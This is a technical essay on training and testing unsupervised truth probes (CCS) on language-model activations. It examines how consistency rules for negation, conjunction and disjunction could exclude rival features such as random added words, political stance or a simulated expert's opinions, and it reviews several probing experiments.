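If negation adds a fixed offset, so that φ(not A) = φ(A) + n for every A, a linear probe can't fit a valuation that makes some atoms true and others false. Negating any atom changes the probe's score by the same amount, c = θ·n. If A is true, its score must be positive and the score of "not A" must be negative, so c must be negative. If B is false, the signs are reversed, so c must be positive. The probe can therefore fit only the valuations that make every atom true or every atom false, and when it fits the all-true valuation, it is detecting the word "not".

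"If-then" has the same difficulty. Let the score of "if A then B" be r times A's score plus s times B's score plus a constant. When B is false, changing A from true to false must change the conditional from false to true. B's contribution stays the same, so r must be negative. The compound's activation therefore has to include A's activation with its truth-related part reversed, as "not" also requires.

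The contrast pairs in CCS already depend on something like this reversal. If changing "Yes" to "No" only added a fixed vector to the activations, normalisation would remove that vector, and the probe would receive the same input for both texts.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both patterns in a single model. They trained linear probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly but ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards. A fixed offset would produce this result, because it shifts all the scores equally, so "not A" still scores high wherever A did. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked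 on negated statements.

They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lies along two directions. One separates true from false statements in the same way whether or not they contain "not", and the other reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 10% and the second for about 38%. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the first dominated. The extent of the reversal also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

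The number of directions that "not" reverses limits how many valuations a probe can fit. For a designer, this is the most promising part of the reply to the counting argument. Suppose "not" reverses k directions of the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds a fixed offset. Write the score of A as g + h, where h comes from the reversed directions. The score of "not A" is then g − h + c, where c comes from the offset. If the two scores have opposite signs, A's score has the same sign as h − c/2. The probe's label for A then depends only on the k reversed directions and a constant, so at most L(n, k + 1) valuations of the n atoms fit.

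If k is 1, a linear probe can fit at most L(100, 2) = 200 valuations of 100 atoms. Each comes from choosing a cut-off along a single line and deciding which side is true. This is far fewer than the 2^100 possible valuations, and the reduction comes from the geometry of negation rather than its truth table. If k is 99 or more, however, all 2^100 may fit.

The designer can estimate k without labels. Under this model, φ(A) − φ(not A) equals twice the part of φ(A) that negation reverses, minus the offset. After subtracting the average difference, the remaining vectors span at most k dimensions, and exactly k if there are enough varied atoms. In real activations, these vectors would probably vary somewhat along many dimensions, so it is more useful to count the dimensions that account for most of the variation. The estimate also depends on the layer. At a layer where "not" is nearly a fixed offset,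 the remaining differences would be small, but so would any difference between correct and incorrect valuations.

### Testing random valuations

A given model may satisfy neither set of assumptions. The designer can test which is closer by assigning random truth values to the atoms, working out the compounds' values from the truth tables, and checking how well a probe can learn the resulting labels.

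The idea comes from control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They worried that a probe trained to identify parts of speech might memorise which words are nouns instead of reading this from the activations. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probe on those tags. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two scores "selectivity". It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, so by this measure the linear probe is far more informative. Selectivity remains a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes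 it as a baseline for probes.

The control labels need the structure that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied a property that varied with how far along a chain of reasoning the activations came from, so one of its controls gave all activations at the same position the same random label. For logical constraints, the relevant structure is the truth tables, and the atoms supply the randomness. The procedure is:

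1. Choose atoms whose truth values are easy to check, such as 50 true and 50 false, and collect activations for them, their negations and their pairwise compounds.
2. Shuffle the 100 truth values among the atoms and compute the value of every compound. Shuffling keeps the number of true atoms, and therefore the number of true conjunctions, the same as in the correct labeling.
3. Train a linear probe on all the atoms and half of the compounds.
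4. On the other half, count how often the probe's value for a compound agrees with the truth table applied to its own values for the atoms.
5. Repeat this with many shuffles, and once with the correct labels, using the same training settings each time.

Every atom has to be in the training set, because nothing else determines its label under a random valuation. Held-out compounds are needed because a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of fewer than about 4,000 training sentences. Results for "and", "or", "if-then" and "not" should be reported separately, since a probe could pass on the first two by simple averaging. It also helps to separate true compounds from false ones, because when half the atoms are true, a probe that rejects every conjunction still agrees with the truth table about 75% of the time.

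If the toy model is roughly right, random valuations will do about as well as the correct labels on held-out "and" and "or" sentences, so adding more of these sentences to the training loss would do little to steer the probe towards truth. If the activations of compounds are unrelated to those of their parts, random valuations will do no better than guessing. The correct labels can still do well if the language model computes the truth value of the compound, and the logical constraints would then rule out many valuations.

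A high score on the random valuations should be interpreted differently from one on Hewitt and Liang's control task, which they designed so that only the probe could learn it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after its own probing method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags despite appearing highly selective by other tests. Representations may themselves make some random labels easy to learn. They do in the toy model, where the averaging happens in the activations and the probe only has to learn the atoms. A high score would therefore reflect a property of the language model, and a simpler probe wouldn't necessarily remove it.

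Testing an untrained network would help show where such a fact comes from. Bao and colleagues trained probes on labelled statements about animals and tested them on new ones. The probes separated true from false perfectly with Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights, but barely at all with random weights. This contrast may not hold for random valuations. Attention layers mix the vectors of earlier tokens, so even an untrained network might average the parts of a compound well enough to pass.

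Neuroscientists use measures similar to the two halves of this test. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* averages decoding accuracy over all 35 ways of dividing eight conditions into two groups of four, which shows how many arbitrary labelings a population of neurons supports. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* trains a decoder to tell red triangles from red circles, then tests it on blue ones.

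*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) used Cover's theorem to argue that the ten-dimensional output layer of its language-model probe could not have memorised 48 questions, since it can fit every labeling of at most 11 points. The bound did not cover the probe's first layer, so the paper also tested each question with a probe trained on the others. These probes were right on 60% of the held-out questions, against 37.3% expected from memorisation. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, 100 atoms is far below the capacity limit, so only the held-out test is informative.

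If a probe fits random valuations poorly, the designer still can't conclude that it would fit all wrong valuations poorly. A few hundred shuffles are a tiny sample of the 2^100 possibilities, and the language model is unlikely to represent any of them. A labeling based on what most people believe could be linearly readable for the same reason that truth is, because the model computes it.

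## Training and testing a probe on compound sentences

Whether "and" and "or" help a probe in practice depends on how the language model processes them and whether the data would reveal that processing. Researchers have trained CCS on compound sentences, and have tested whether probes trained on atomic sentences also work on compound ones. Nobody appears to have published a probe trained to make its value for "A and B" consistent with its values for A and B.

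### Building the data

The atoms should be facts that people can check and that the model gets right when asked directly. Then, if a probe fails on "A and B", the reason is not that the model gets A or B wrong. It also helps if the atoms are logically independent, which usually rules out joining two answers to the same question.

If statements are paired at random, most conjunctions "A and B" are false, so a probe can score well by rejecting them all. Making half of the conjunctions true removes this shortcut but makes another one more accurate, which is to judge only A and ignore B. If the false conjunctions are split equally between "only A is true", "only B is true" and "neither is true", a probe that does this gets all the true conjunctions and two-thirds of the false ones right, for an accuracy of 83%.

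A better design joins each pair of atoms twice, once with "and" and once with "or", and reports accuracy separately for each row of the truth table. The most informative rows are those where one atom is true and the other false, because the conjunction is then false and the disjunction true. A probe that ignores the connective gives both sentences the same answer, so it is right on exactly half of these sentences.

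The designer should normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts across the whole question set rather than separately for each connective. Normalising separately subtracts the average "and" sentence from the conjunctions and the average "or" sentence from the disjunctions. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, which a linear probe may need to tell them apart.

In English, "A or B" can mean that at least one of them is true, as in the truth table, or that exactly one is. Writing "A or B, or both" specifies the first reading. The two readings differ only when both atoms are true, so including the plain wording for some of the same pairs shows how much the ambiguity matters.

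The negated atoms in the question set should be true as often as they are false, so that "not" gives no clue to the answer. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026), which studies harmful and harmless statements, includes a control for negation that replaces "not" with a meaningless string, "ttt". In models that separated the two kinds of statement well, this made the scores worse, as it should if the probe depends on the meaning of "not". The same control would work for "and" and "or".

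Finally, the designer should split the atoms into training and test groups before forming any compounds. With 80 atoms for training and 20 for testing, there are 3,160 training pairs and 190 test pairs. The other 1,600 pairs combine an atom from each group and belong in neither set. If the designer splits the compounds at random instead, nearly every test sentence contains atoms the probe has already seen. (Unlike the test with random valuations, which needs every atom in training, this one is meant to find out whether the probe works on new facts.)

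### CCS on conjunctions and disjunctions

An independent researcher tested CCS on compound sentences made from TruthfulQA, running about 500 evaluations and describing them in an informal online write-up. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, each with several correct and incorrect answers. The researcher used these to build 1,634 items with a single answer, 1,564 that joined two answers with "and", and 1,591 that joined two with "or". About half the items in each set were correct. In a typical "and" prompt, the researcher asked whether the correct answer would be both of two quoted answers, and ended the prompt with "True" or "False".

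The models were Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. For Llama 2, the activations came from layer 40 of 80. The researcher trained separate CCS probes on the simple items, the conjunctions, the disjunctions and all three together, then tested each probe on all three sets.

On Llama 2, CCS did not reliably find the correct answers in any set, and probes mostly failed to carry over from one set to another. Results were better on Llama 3, where accuracy was 75 ± 4% on simple items and conjunctions but no better than chance on disjunctions.

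Random probes on Llama 3 averaged 65% on simple items, 57% on conjunctions and 55% on disjunctions. These baselines exceed 50%, perhaps because the scoring keeps the better of the two readings of the scale. CCS beat these baselines by about 10 points on simple items and 18 on conjunctions.

The researcher also took the questions that probes trained on simple items got entirely right, and measured how many of them the other probes still got right:

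| Training data | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 36.1 ± 27.1% | 77.9 ± 30.6% |
| Disjunctions | 32.4 ± 28.8% | 51.2 ± 43.0% |
| All three sets | 60.5 ± 23.5% | 50.6 ± 43.4% |

On Llama 2, the probes trained on compounds lost about two-thirds of these questions, which suggests they had found different features. The Llama 3 column is based on only six probes of each kind, and their results vary so widely that the differences within the column may be noise.

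The researcher attributes the disjunction results to the model confusing the inclusive and exclusive meanings of "or". This is unlikely to be the full explanation. Suppose a probe tracked the exclusive meaning perfectly, and a third of the true disjunctions had two true parts. It would be wrong on one-sixth of the items and still score 83%. For its accuracy to fall to 55%, nine in ten of the true disjunctions would need two true parts.

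These experiments did not test the logical rules for "and" and "or". CCS treats "A and B" as a separate question with its own contrast pair, and its loss has no term connecting that question to A or B. The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues covers any set of yes-no questions, compound or not, so a probe can label both atoms false and their conjunction true and still have zero loss. In the earlier notation, the training left 2^m labelings, not 2^n. The write-up proposes a loss that ties compounds to their parts, but only as future work.

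Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no probe trained with such a loss, though one may exist in a blog post or forum. The closest method is LOVER, from *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, which relates whole solutions to each other and uses no "and" or "or" sentences. The extension of CCS by Sadiekh and colleagues uses only statements and their opposites. The evidence on whether the idea could work is therefore indirect.

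### Whether probes trained on atoms carry over

If the truth of atomic and compound sentences lies along different directions in the activations, no single linear probe can satisfy the constraints by tracking truth. Supervised probes are a good way to check whether the directions differ, because the labels make clear what the probe was trained to find.

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on atomic statements from six topics, using Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true sentence higher than a random false one. All the probes met their criterion for success, an AUROC above 0.5, on both connectives. The probes did clearly worse on disjunctions for three topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations), and Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.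 The test compounds contained facts from the training set, so the experiment does not show how well the probes would do on compounds of new facts.

AUROC is also a lenient measure here because it depends only on how the probe ranks sentences. A probe could score 1.0 on conjunctions while giving every one of them a value above one half. And if the activation of a compound were the average of its parts, as in the additive toy model, true conjunctions would still rank above false ones, and likewise for disjunctions. A stricter test would pool conjunctions and disjunctions that each join one true and one false sentence, because averaging without any contribution from the connective would then give an AUROC of 0.5.

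Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts about cities worked well on conjunctions of two such facts at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They did not test "or", but they did test counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Such a statement is logically a compound of five atoms, because its truth depends only on whether each city is in Germany. The probes failed on these statements. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Performance began to break down at lists of three. A designer working with models of this size should probably use only compounds with two parts.

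Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that truth has two directions, one general and one that reverses with "not". Poulis and colleagues argue that this finding reflects the single layer Bürger and colleagues examined, where the model is partway from one direction to the other. Any finding about "and" or "or" from one layer may also be specific to that layer.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions that separated true from false on simple facts, negations and conjunctions became almost perpendicular to the ones they had found without it. Atoms and compounds should therefore share one prompt. Otherwise, a change of prompt alone may make a probe fail on compounds.

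### How surrounding text shifts a probe's values

In "A and B", the model reads B just after A. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues studied how a preceding sentence affects a probe's value for the next one in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They used Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each test item paired a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", with a hypothesis that the premise supported or contradicted, such as "The children are wet".

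The probes' outputs generally shifted in the right direction, even when training had included no premises, but irrelevant text shifted them too. For each probe, the researchers replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or with random characters, and divided the resulting shift by the shift from the real premise, so the ideal ratio is 0. On Llama-2-7b, probes trained without premises had average ratios between about 0.7 and 1.2, which means irrelevant text shifted their outputs roughly as much as the real premise did. Training with premises lowered the average ratios to between 0.4 and 0.8.

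This means that a difference between a probe's values for B and for "A and B" may come from the extra words. The designer can check by joining each B to several true atoms and several false ones. The difference between the probe's average values with true and with false atoms is the effect of A's truth value, and the variation among the true atoms shows how much the wording contributes. The result is also a reason to train on compounds rather than train on atoms and hope the probe transfers.

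Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of premises in Llama-2-13b towards "false" along the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of the hypotheses they supported by about ten percentage points at most. The model therefore seems to use something close to what the probe measures when it evaluates later text. It would have to do this to work out whether "A and B" is true from whether A and B are each true.

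### When the model's own credences are incoherent

A constraint can also be too strict. Suppose a probe reads the model's credences exactly, and in one conjunction out of ten the model gives "A and B" a credence 0.2 higher than it gives A. A squared penalty then averages 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004 per conjunction. A probe that instead reads a feature consistent with every rule, such as what a careful reference book would assert, incurs no penalty. If the two probes do equally well on the rest of the loss, training favours the second at any positive weight on the constraint. Adding more rules creates more opportunities for this to happen.

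How likely it is depends on the model. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated probabilities were often incoherent, with systematic deviations like those of people. The best current models are much closer to coherence. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources, and asked in separate calls for the probability of a claim X, of each possible state z of some hidden factor, and of X given each z. Coherence requires

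P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X given z)

This is the third condition of the coherence theorem, with each conjunction written as a product. Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Conjunctions were a weak spot. When X was a conjunction of linked claims and the evidence was in words such as "usually", the gap reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Haiku, or about 15 and 19 percentage points near one half. On items that stated all the numbers and needed only a calculation, no model's average exceeded 0.055. (HoVer, the source of the conjunctions, also had a version with numbers, which this last figure leaves out.)

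Potash asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish gaps that appear only in some wordings from gaps that persist across them. Four of the seven models had persistent incoherence, though it was slight in GPT-6.1 Sol. Averaging a probe's values over several wordings would remove only the gaps that depend on wording.

Larger gaps came with larger errors in every model, so making credences more coherent may often improve them. But the error was mostly in the direct answer about X for Gemini, and mostly in the sum calculated from the other answers for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a designer can't assume that the atoms are right and the compounds need correcting. The comparison covers only 90 items per model, and it uses answers that the models wrote after reasoning, which may be more or less coherent than credences read from their activations.

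*LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to ICLR 2026, tests a different ability, recognising whether statements in the prompt are consistent. GPT-5 and the other leading models it tested were right about 85 to 95% of the time when judging whether a given labeling of two to five statements was contradictory. Listing every consistent labeling was much harder. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 34% of its lists exactly right. Newer models may well do better, but probing research often uses small open models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 50.5% of the time on the judging task with two statements, even with worked examples. A model that can't recognise a contradiction may still have coherent credences in simple facts, but there is less reason to expect it.

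One remedy is to allow small violations. If d is the amount by which the probe's values for a group of sentences break a rule, the penalty d² becomes max{0, |d| − ε}². The designer can choose ε by training a probe with labels on easy facts and measuring how far its values typically break the rules. In the example, an ε of 0.2 removes the penalty on the model's real credences. The real credences and the rival then have the same loss, so the loss no longer favors the rival, but it doesn't favor the real credences either.

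The Contradiction Index proposed by Sadiekh and colleagues penalises uncertainty as well as contradiction. It is the probability that a statement and its negation are both true or both false, if the two values are treated as independent. A coherent probe that gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.3 to its negation scores 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a coherent probe that is certain scores 0. The squared violation of the negation rule is zero in both cases.

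### Telling the failures apart

A probe can be inaccurate on compound sentences for several reasons, which need different fixes. Training two supervised probes, one on labelled compounds and one on labelled atoms, distinguishes most of these causes. Both probes should use easy facts and be tested on compounds whose atoms were held out of training.

| Cause | Probe trained on compounds | Probe trained on atoms | Further sign |
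|---|---|---|---|
| No usable information about the compound at this layer | Fails on mixed pairs | Fails on mixed pairs | Other layers may do better |
| Compounds use a different direction from atoms | Works | Fails | The two probes' weights point in different directions |
| The model reads "or" as exclusive | May work | Fails on disjunctions with two true parts | Adding "or both" helps |
| Unsupervised training found another feature | Works | Works | Results often change with the random starting point |
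| The constraint excludes the model's credences | Works | Works | Both supervised probes break the rules, in several wordings |

The last two rows are the easiest to confuse because in both, the supervised probes are accurate and the unsupervised probe is not. To distinguish them, the designer can train a supervised probe on atoms and compounds together, compute its unsupervised loss, and compare each term of that loss with the same term for the unsupervised probe.

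Suppose the supervised probe has a loss of 0.030, of which 0.022 comes from the rules for "and" and "or", and the unsupervised probe has a total loss of 0.010. Those rules are then pulling training away from the accurate probe, and the designer should reduce their weight or drop the compounds that the model handles badly. Accuracy on known atoms should recover as the weight goes down. If the supervised probe has the lower loss, the unsupervised probe's training has stopped too early or settled in a poor solution, and more random starts may help. If the two losses are about equal, the loss doesn't distinguish the probes, and neither longer training nor a different weight will change that.

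## Checking the probe against other features that are consistent

If an unsupervised probe has the same loss as an accurate supervised one but gives different answers, it may be tracking another feature that satisfies the rules as well as truth does. The designer can't check every feature, but can think of plausible ones and work out which of them the rules exclude.

### A test for rival features

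Contrast pairs alone cannot exclude a feature that has a value of 0 or 1 for every question, such as whether a particular expert would answer "Yes". Compound sentences can exclude such a feature if its value on some compound differs from the value that the truth tables give, based on its values on the parts. The designer can check this without knowing which sentences are true.

Even tests of "not", the simplest connective, have exposed probes that read features other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on LLaMA 30b with labelled statements that contained few negations. At the last layer, the probes were right on 82.6% of scientific facts from a dataset left out of training, but on only 40.8% of the negations of such facts. Adding the plain versions of those facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations of scientific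 facts to only 52.6%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that matches truth on plain statements but breaks the rule for "not".

### Words attached to the prompt

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each prompt to decide whether to end it with "Banana" or "Shed", and let f be 1 for "Banana" and 0 for "Shed". The prompt for "A and B" gets its own toss, so f(A and B) equals f(A) · f(B) half the time, whatever words A and B received. Each further compound also gets its own toss, so f is consistent on all M compounds with probability 2^−M, which is about one in a million for 20 compounds.

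The designer can use the same calculation to decide how many compounds to include. If a model represented a million independent features of this kind, the expected number that passed 40 compounds would be about 0.000001. Letting either end of the scale mean "true" at most doubles the chance that a feature passes, and conjunctions can also determine which end means "true". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

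A random word also has a high loss, averaging 0.625 per conjunction under the linear rules for credences, compared with zero for the correct labeling. The gradient would therefore push the probe strongly away from the random word during training, provided that the probe can fit something better.

This depends on how the designer builds the compounds. If each compound joins two finished prompts, including the word "Banana" or "Shed" in each, then it contains "Banana" whenever either part does. The feature "contains Banana" then satisfies the rule for "or" on every pair. It breaks the rule for "and" when one part has "Banana" and the other has "Shed", so the question set needs conjunctions as well as disjunctions to exclude it.

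### Truth combined with a surface feature

A probe could also track truth on some questions and its opposite on others. Let t(A) be the truth value of A, and let s(A) be a surface feature such as topic, with value 1 if A is about geography and 0 otherwise. The exclusive-or of t(A) and s(A), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, reverses the truth value on geography questions and matches it on the rest. This feature satisfies the constraint on contrast pairs and the rule for "not", because a sentence and its negation have the same topic.

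The rule for "and" is harder to satisfy. Working through the cases gives the value that the surface feature of "A and B" would need:

| s(A) | s(B) | Value that s(A and B) needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | the truth value of B |
| 0 | 1 | the truth value of A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 if A and B have the same truth value, otherwise 0 |

In every row except the top one, the required value depends on which atoms are true. If half of the atoms are true, a surface feature unrelated to truth will have that value only about half the time. The only dependable way to pass is for s to be 0 on every sentence, which makes the combined feature the same as truth.

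Some of these combinations fail on every pair. Suppose s is 1 for texts of more than ten words, and every conjunction and disjunction is that long but no atom is. The combined feature is then correct on every atom and reversed on every compound, so it always breaks the rules for "and" and "or".

### What other people believe

If a person has a view on every atom and reasons correctly from those views, their beliefs form a valuation and therefore pass the whole test, however many compounds it includes.

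Real people's beliefs don't always follow these rules. Someone with no opinion about A believes neither A nor "not A", which breaks the rule for "not". Majority opinion can also break the rule for "and", even when everybody is consistent. If 60% of people believe A, 60% believe B and 36% believe both, most people believe A and most believe B, but most reject "A and B". If 95% believe A and 95% believe B, at least 90% must believe both, so the rule holds for widely shared beliefs and fails mainly on disputed ones.

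The probe could still plausibly be reading majority opinion, because a language model may represent the beliefs of one typical person instead of the results of a survey. That person's beliefs could be perfectly consistent but wrong about many atomic propositions.

### The Banana and Shed experiment

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods pick up features like these. They used no compound statements, so their experiments concern the rival features that contrast pairs don't rule out. They tested Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B. The methods included CCS, PCA (which finds the direction along which the contrast-pair differences vary most) and k-means (which sorts the differences into two clusters). They trained each method from 50 random starting points.

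In the first experiment, each pair of prompts contained the same film review, called "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the other. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. The researchers then added "Banana" to both prompts in half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. CCS results split into two groups, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

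The effect varied with the task and model. When the task was to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla still mostly found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the word instead. The effect was weaker on the instruction-trained T5, though some CCS probes on it also learned the word.

A reader objected in an online discussion that a probe for the word should not have a low CCS loss. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a "Banana" detector gives both texts 1 or both texts 0. Its consistency loss is then 1 on every pair. The researchers answered that the probe detects a combination of the added word and the answer before it:

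| Answer | Added word | "Banana" detector | Probe the researchers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative | Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive | Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative | Shed | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the two texts in each pair have opposite values, so the loss is zero. The averaged estimate for each question depends only on the added word.

This combination is an exclusive-or. A linear probe cannot compute it from one direction for the word and another for the answer, so the model has to represent it along a further direction. Normalisation does not remove that direction, because the combination has the same average in the "positive" and "negative" groups. The researchers said they had seen this structure in activation plots they left out of the paper. They said it was speculation that models often represent such combinations, but participants in a later forum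 discussion reported that models do seem to compute many of them.

They also pointed out that CCS needs the same kind of combination to work. The statement "the sentiment is positive" is true when the review's sentiment matches the final word. It is therefore unclear how a stronger normalisation could remove the Banana combination without also removing truth.

### Alice's opinions

The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, gave a review, and reported whether Alice thought it was positive or negative, which the researchers chose at random. CCS, PCA and k-means predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

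A footnote in the paper gives another explanation for this result. The feature might only register whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the final word of the prompt, in which case the probe has not found a representation of anyone's beliefs. Another difficulty is that the prompt presents Alice as reliable, so a model that accepted this description could reasonably treat her opinion as the right answer.

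Compounds could help separate these explanations. Suppose the prompt says that Alice accepts A and rejects B, but doesn't give her opinion on "A and B" or "A or B". Someone with her beliefs would reject the conjunction and accept the disjunction. Word matching predicts no such difference, because the prompt contains one "true" and one "false" for either compound. If the designer instead chose Alice's opinions on the compounds at random, they would be inconsistent and would fail the compound test, as the random words do.

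In the third experiment, the task was to choose the right topic for a text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt never gave Alice's opinion on the text in question, but it began with three worked examples in which she either answered correctly throughout or gave wrong answers about companies because she was against capitalism. The researchers used the non-company texts to decide which end of the scale meant "true", so a probe that followed Alice would be visibly wrong about companies. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes followed her while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means still classified the company texts accurately.

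This is weaker evidence than the second experiment, since the other two models did not show the effect. T5-11B mostly learned whether a text was about a company, and the instruction-trained T5 remained accurate on all the texts. Alice would fail the compound test if she reversed every answer about companies, including answers to compounds, because she would break the rule for "and" whenever exactly one part was true. She would pass if she were wrong about the atoms but reasoned correctly from them.

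Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers of CCS with those of PCA, which uses no consistency loss. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. The researchers took the higher agreement as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. But two methods could also agree more often than independent ones because the same questions are hard for both. Schouten and Bloem's later experiments, which removed each loss term in turn, are more direct evidence.

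Farquhar and colleagues predict that methods with additional consistency properties would avoid trivial distractors such as Banana and Shed but would still find the beliefs of simulated people. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. The compound test supports the first prediction, and it supports the second for people who reason consistently.

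However, the experiments don't establish that unsupervised probes find simulated beliefs in practice. In the online post about the paper, the researchers reported looking for such a case using statements that implied a political stance with mistaken beliefs. The probes they got were inconsistent and inaccurate, perhaps because Chinchilla was not capable enough. Most of the researchers still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90 to 95%, and one gave it 75%.

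### Newer tests with more realistic features

Canavan and colleagues ran similar tests in 2026 on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model, without further training. They compared CCS and PCA with several other methods, including prompting. Each item contained a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the task was to say which was better. They then chose one solution at random and made it stand out.

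Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as the chosen solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the chosen solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops, and within 2 points when it was in the past or future tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion has the largest effect because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

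Two other datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political stance. For prompts about correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political stance better than correctness. In Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. For prompts about explicitness, the predictions of every method except one based on repeated prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

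Political stance fails the consistency test, but it is harder to rule out than a random word. Let f be 1 for left-wing statements and 0 for right-wing ones. Negating a statement often reverses its stance, and joining two statements with the same stance preserves it. But f fails when a left-wing statement is joined to a right-wing one. Consistency requires f to be 0 if they are joined by "and" and 1 if they are joined by "or", yet both combined statements have the same mix of stances.

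A linear probe may still turn political slant into a labeling that passes the compound test. If compounds behave roughly as in the additive toy model, the offset for each connective can push conjunctions of a left-wing and a right-wing statement below one half, and disjunctions of the two above it. The probe's values then match the beliefs of someone who accepts every left-wing statement and rejects every right-wing one. A random word in the prompt cannot become consistent this way if each compound has its own word, unrelated to the words of its parts. The designer should therefore apply the compound test to the trained probe's values as well as to the feature that might explain them. We should also expect tests with "and" and "or" to exclude features of the prompt better than features of what the sentences say.

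Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that at least some would track the right feature. The other added easy labelled data, comparisons between numbers, either as an extra term alongside the CCS loss or to weight the probes in an ensemble. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The PCA ensembles avoided tracking political stance on LIAR but, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, were less successful on Civil Comments. Normalising separately within clusters of similar activations, which is designed to reduce such distractions, made no appreciable difference to CCS or PCA when the professor's opinion was present.

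They did not test more elaborate consistency properties than those in CCS and the prompting methods, so it is unknown how much constraints on compound statements would have helped on these datasets.

### Why coherence does not identify belief

Levinstein and Herrmann base their argument that coherence cannot isolate truth on properties such as "true and commonly believed". If P(x) means that people commonly believe x, then for any probability function Pr,

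Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1

The second term is the probability that x lacks property P. A probe can therefore satisfy the consistency term in CCS by giving the first probability to the "Yes" text and the second to the "No" text. The same equation holds for any other property.

But the equation does not show that "true and commonly believed" is coherent across sentences. Suppose most people think the capital of Australia is Sydney. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" then gets 0 because most people don't believe it, and its negation gets 0 because it is false, which breaks the rule for "not". "True and easily verifiable" fails in the same way on truths that are hard to verify. These two features therefore break this rule on exactly the questions where they differ from truth, provided the question set includes the negations.

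The argument is stronger for properties that assign a truth value to every sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein list "true at world w" among the rivals, where w is a possible state of the world, such as one in which Sydney is the capital of Australia. This property satisfies every truth-table rule. They expect many structures to remain approximately coherent even if researchers use a larger and more varied set of compound sentences.

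They propose four conditions that an internal representation should satisfy to count as a belief, each to a greater or lesser degree:

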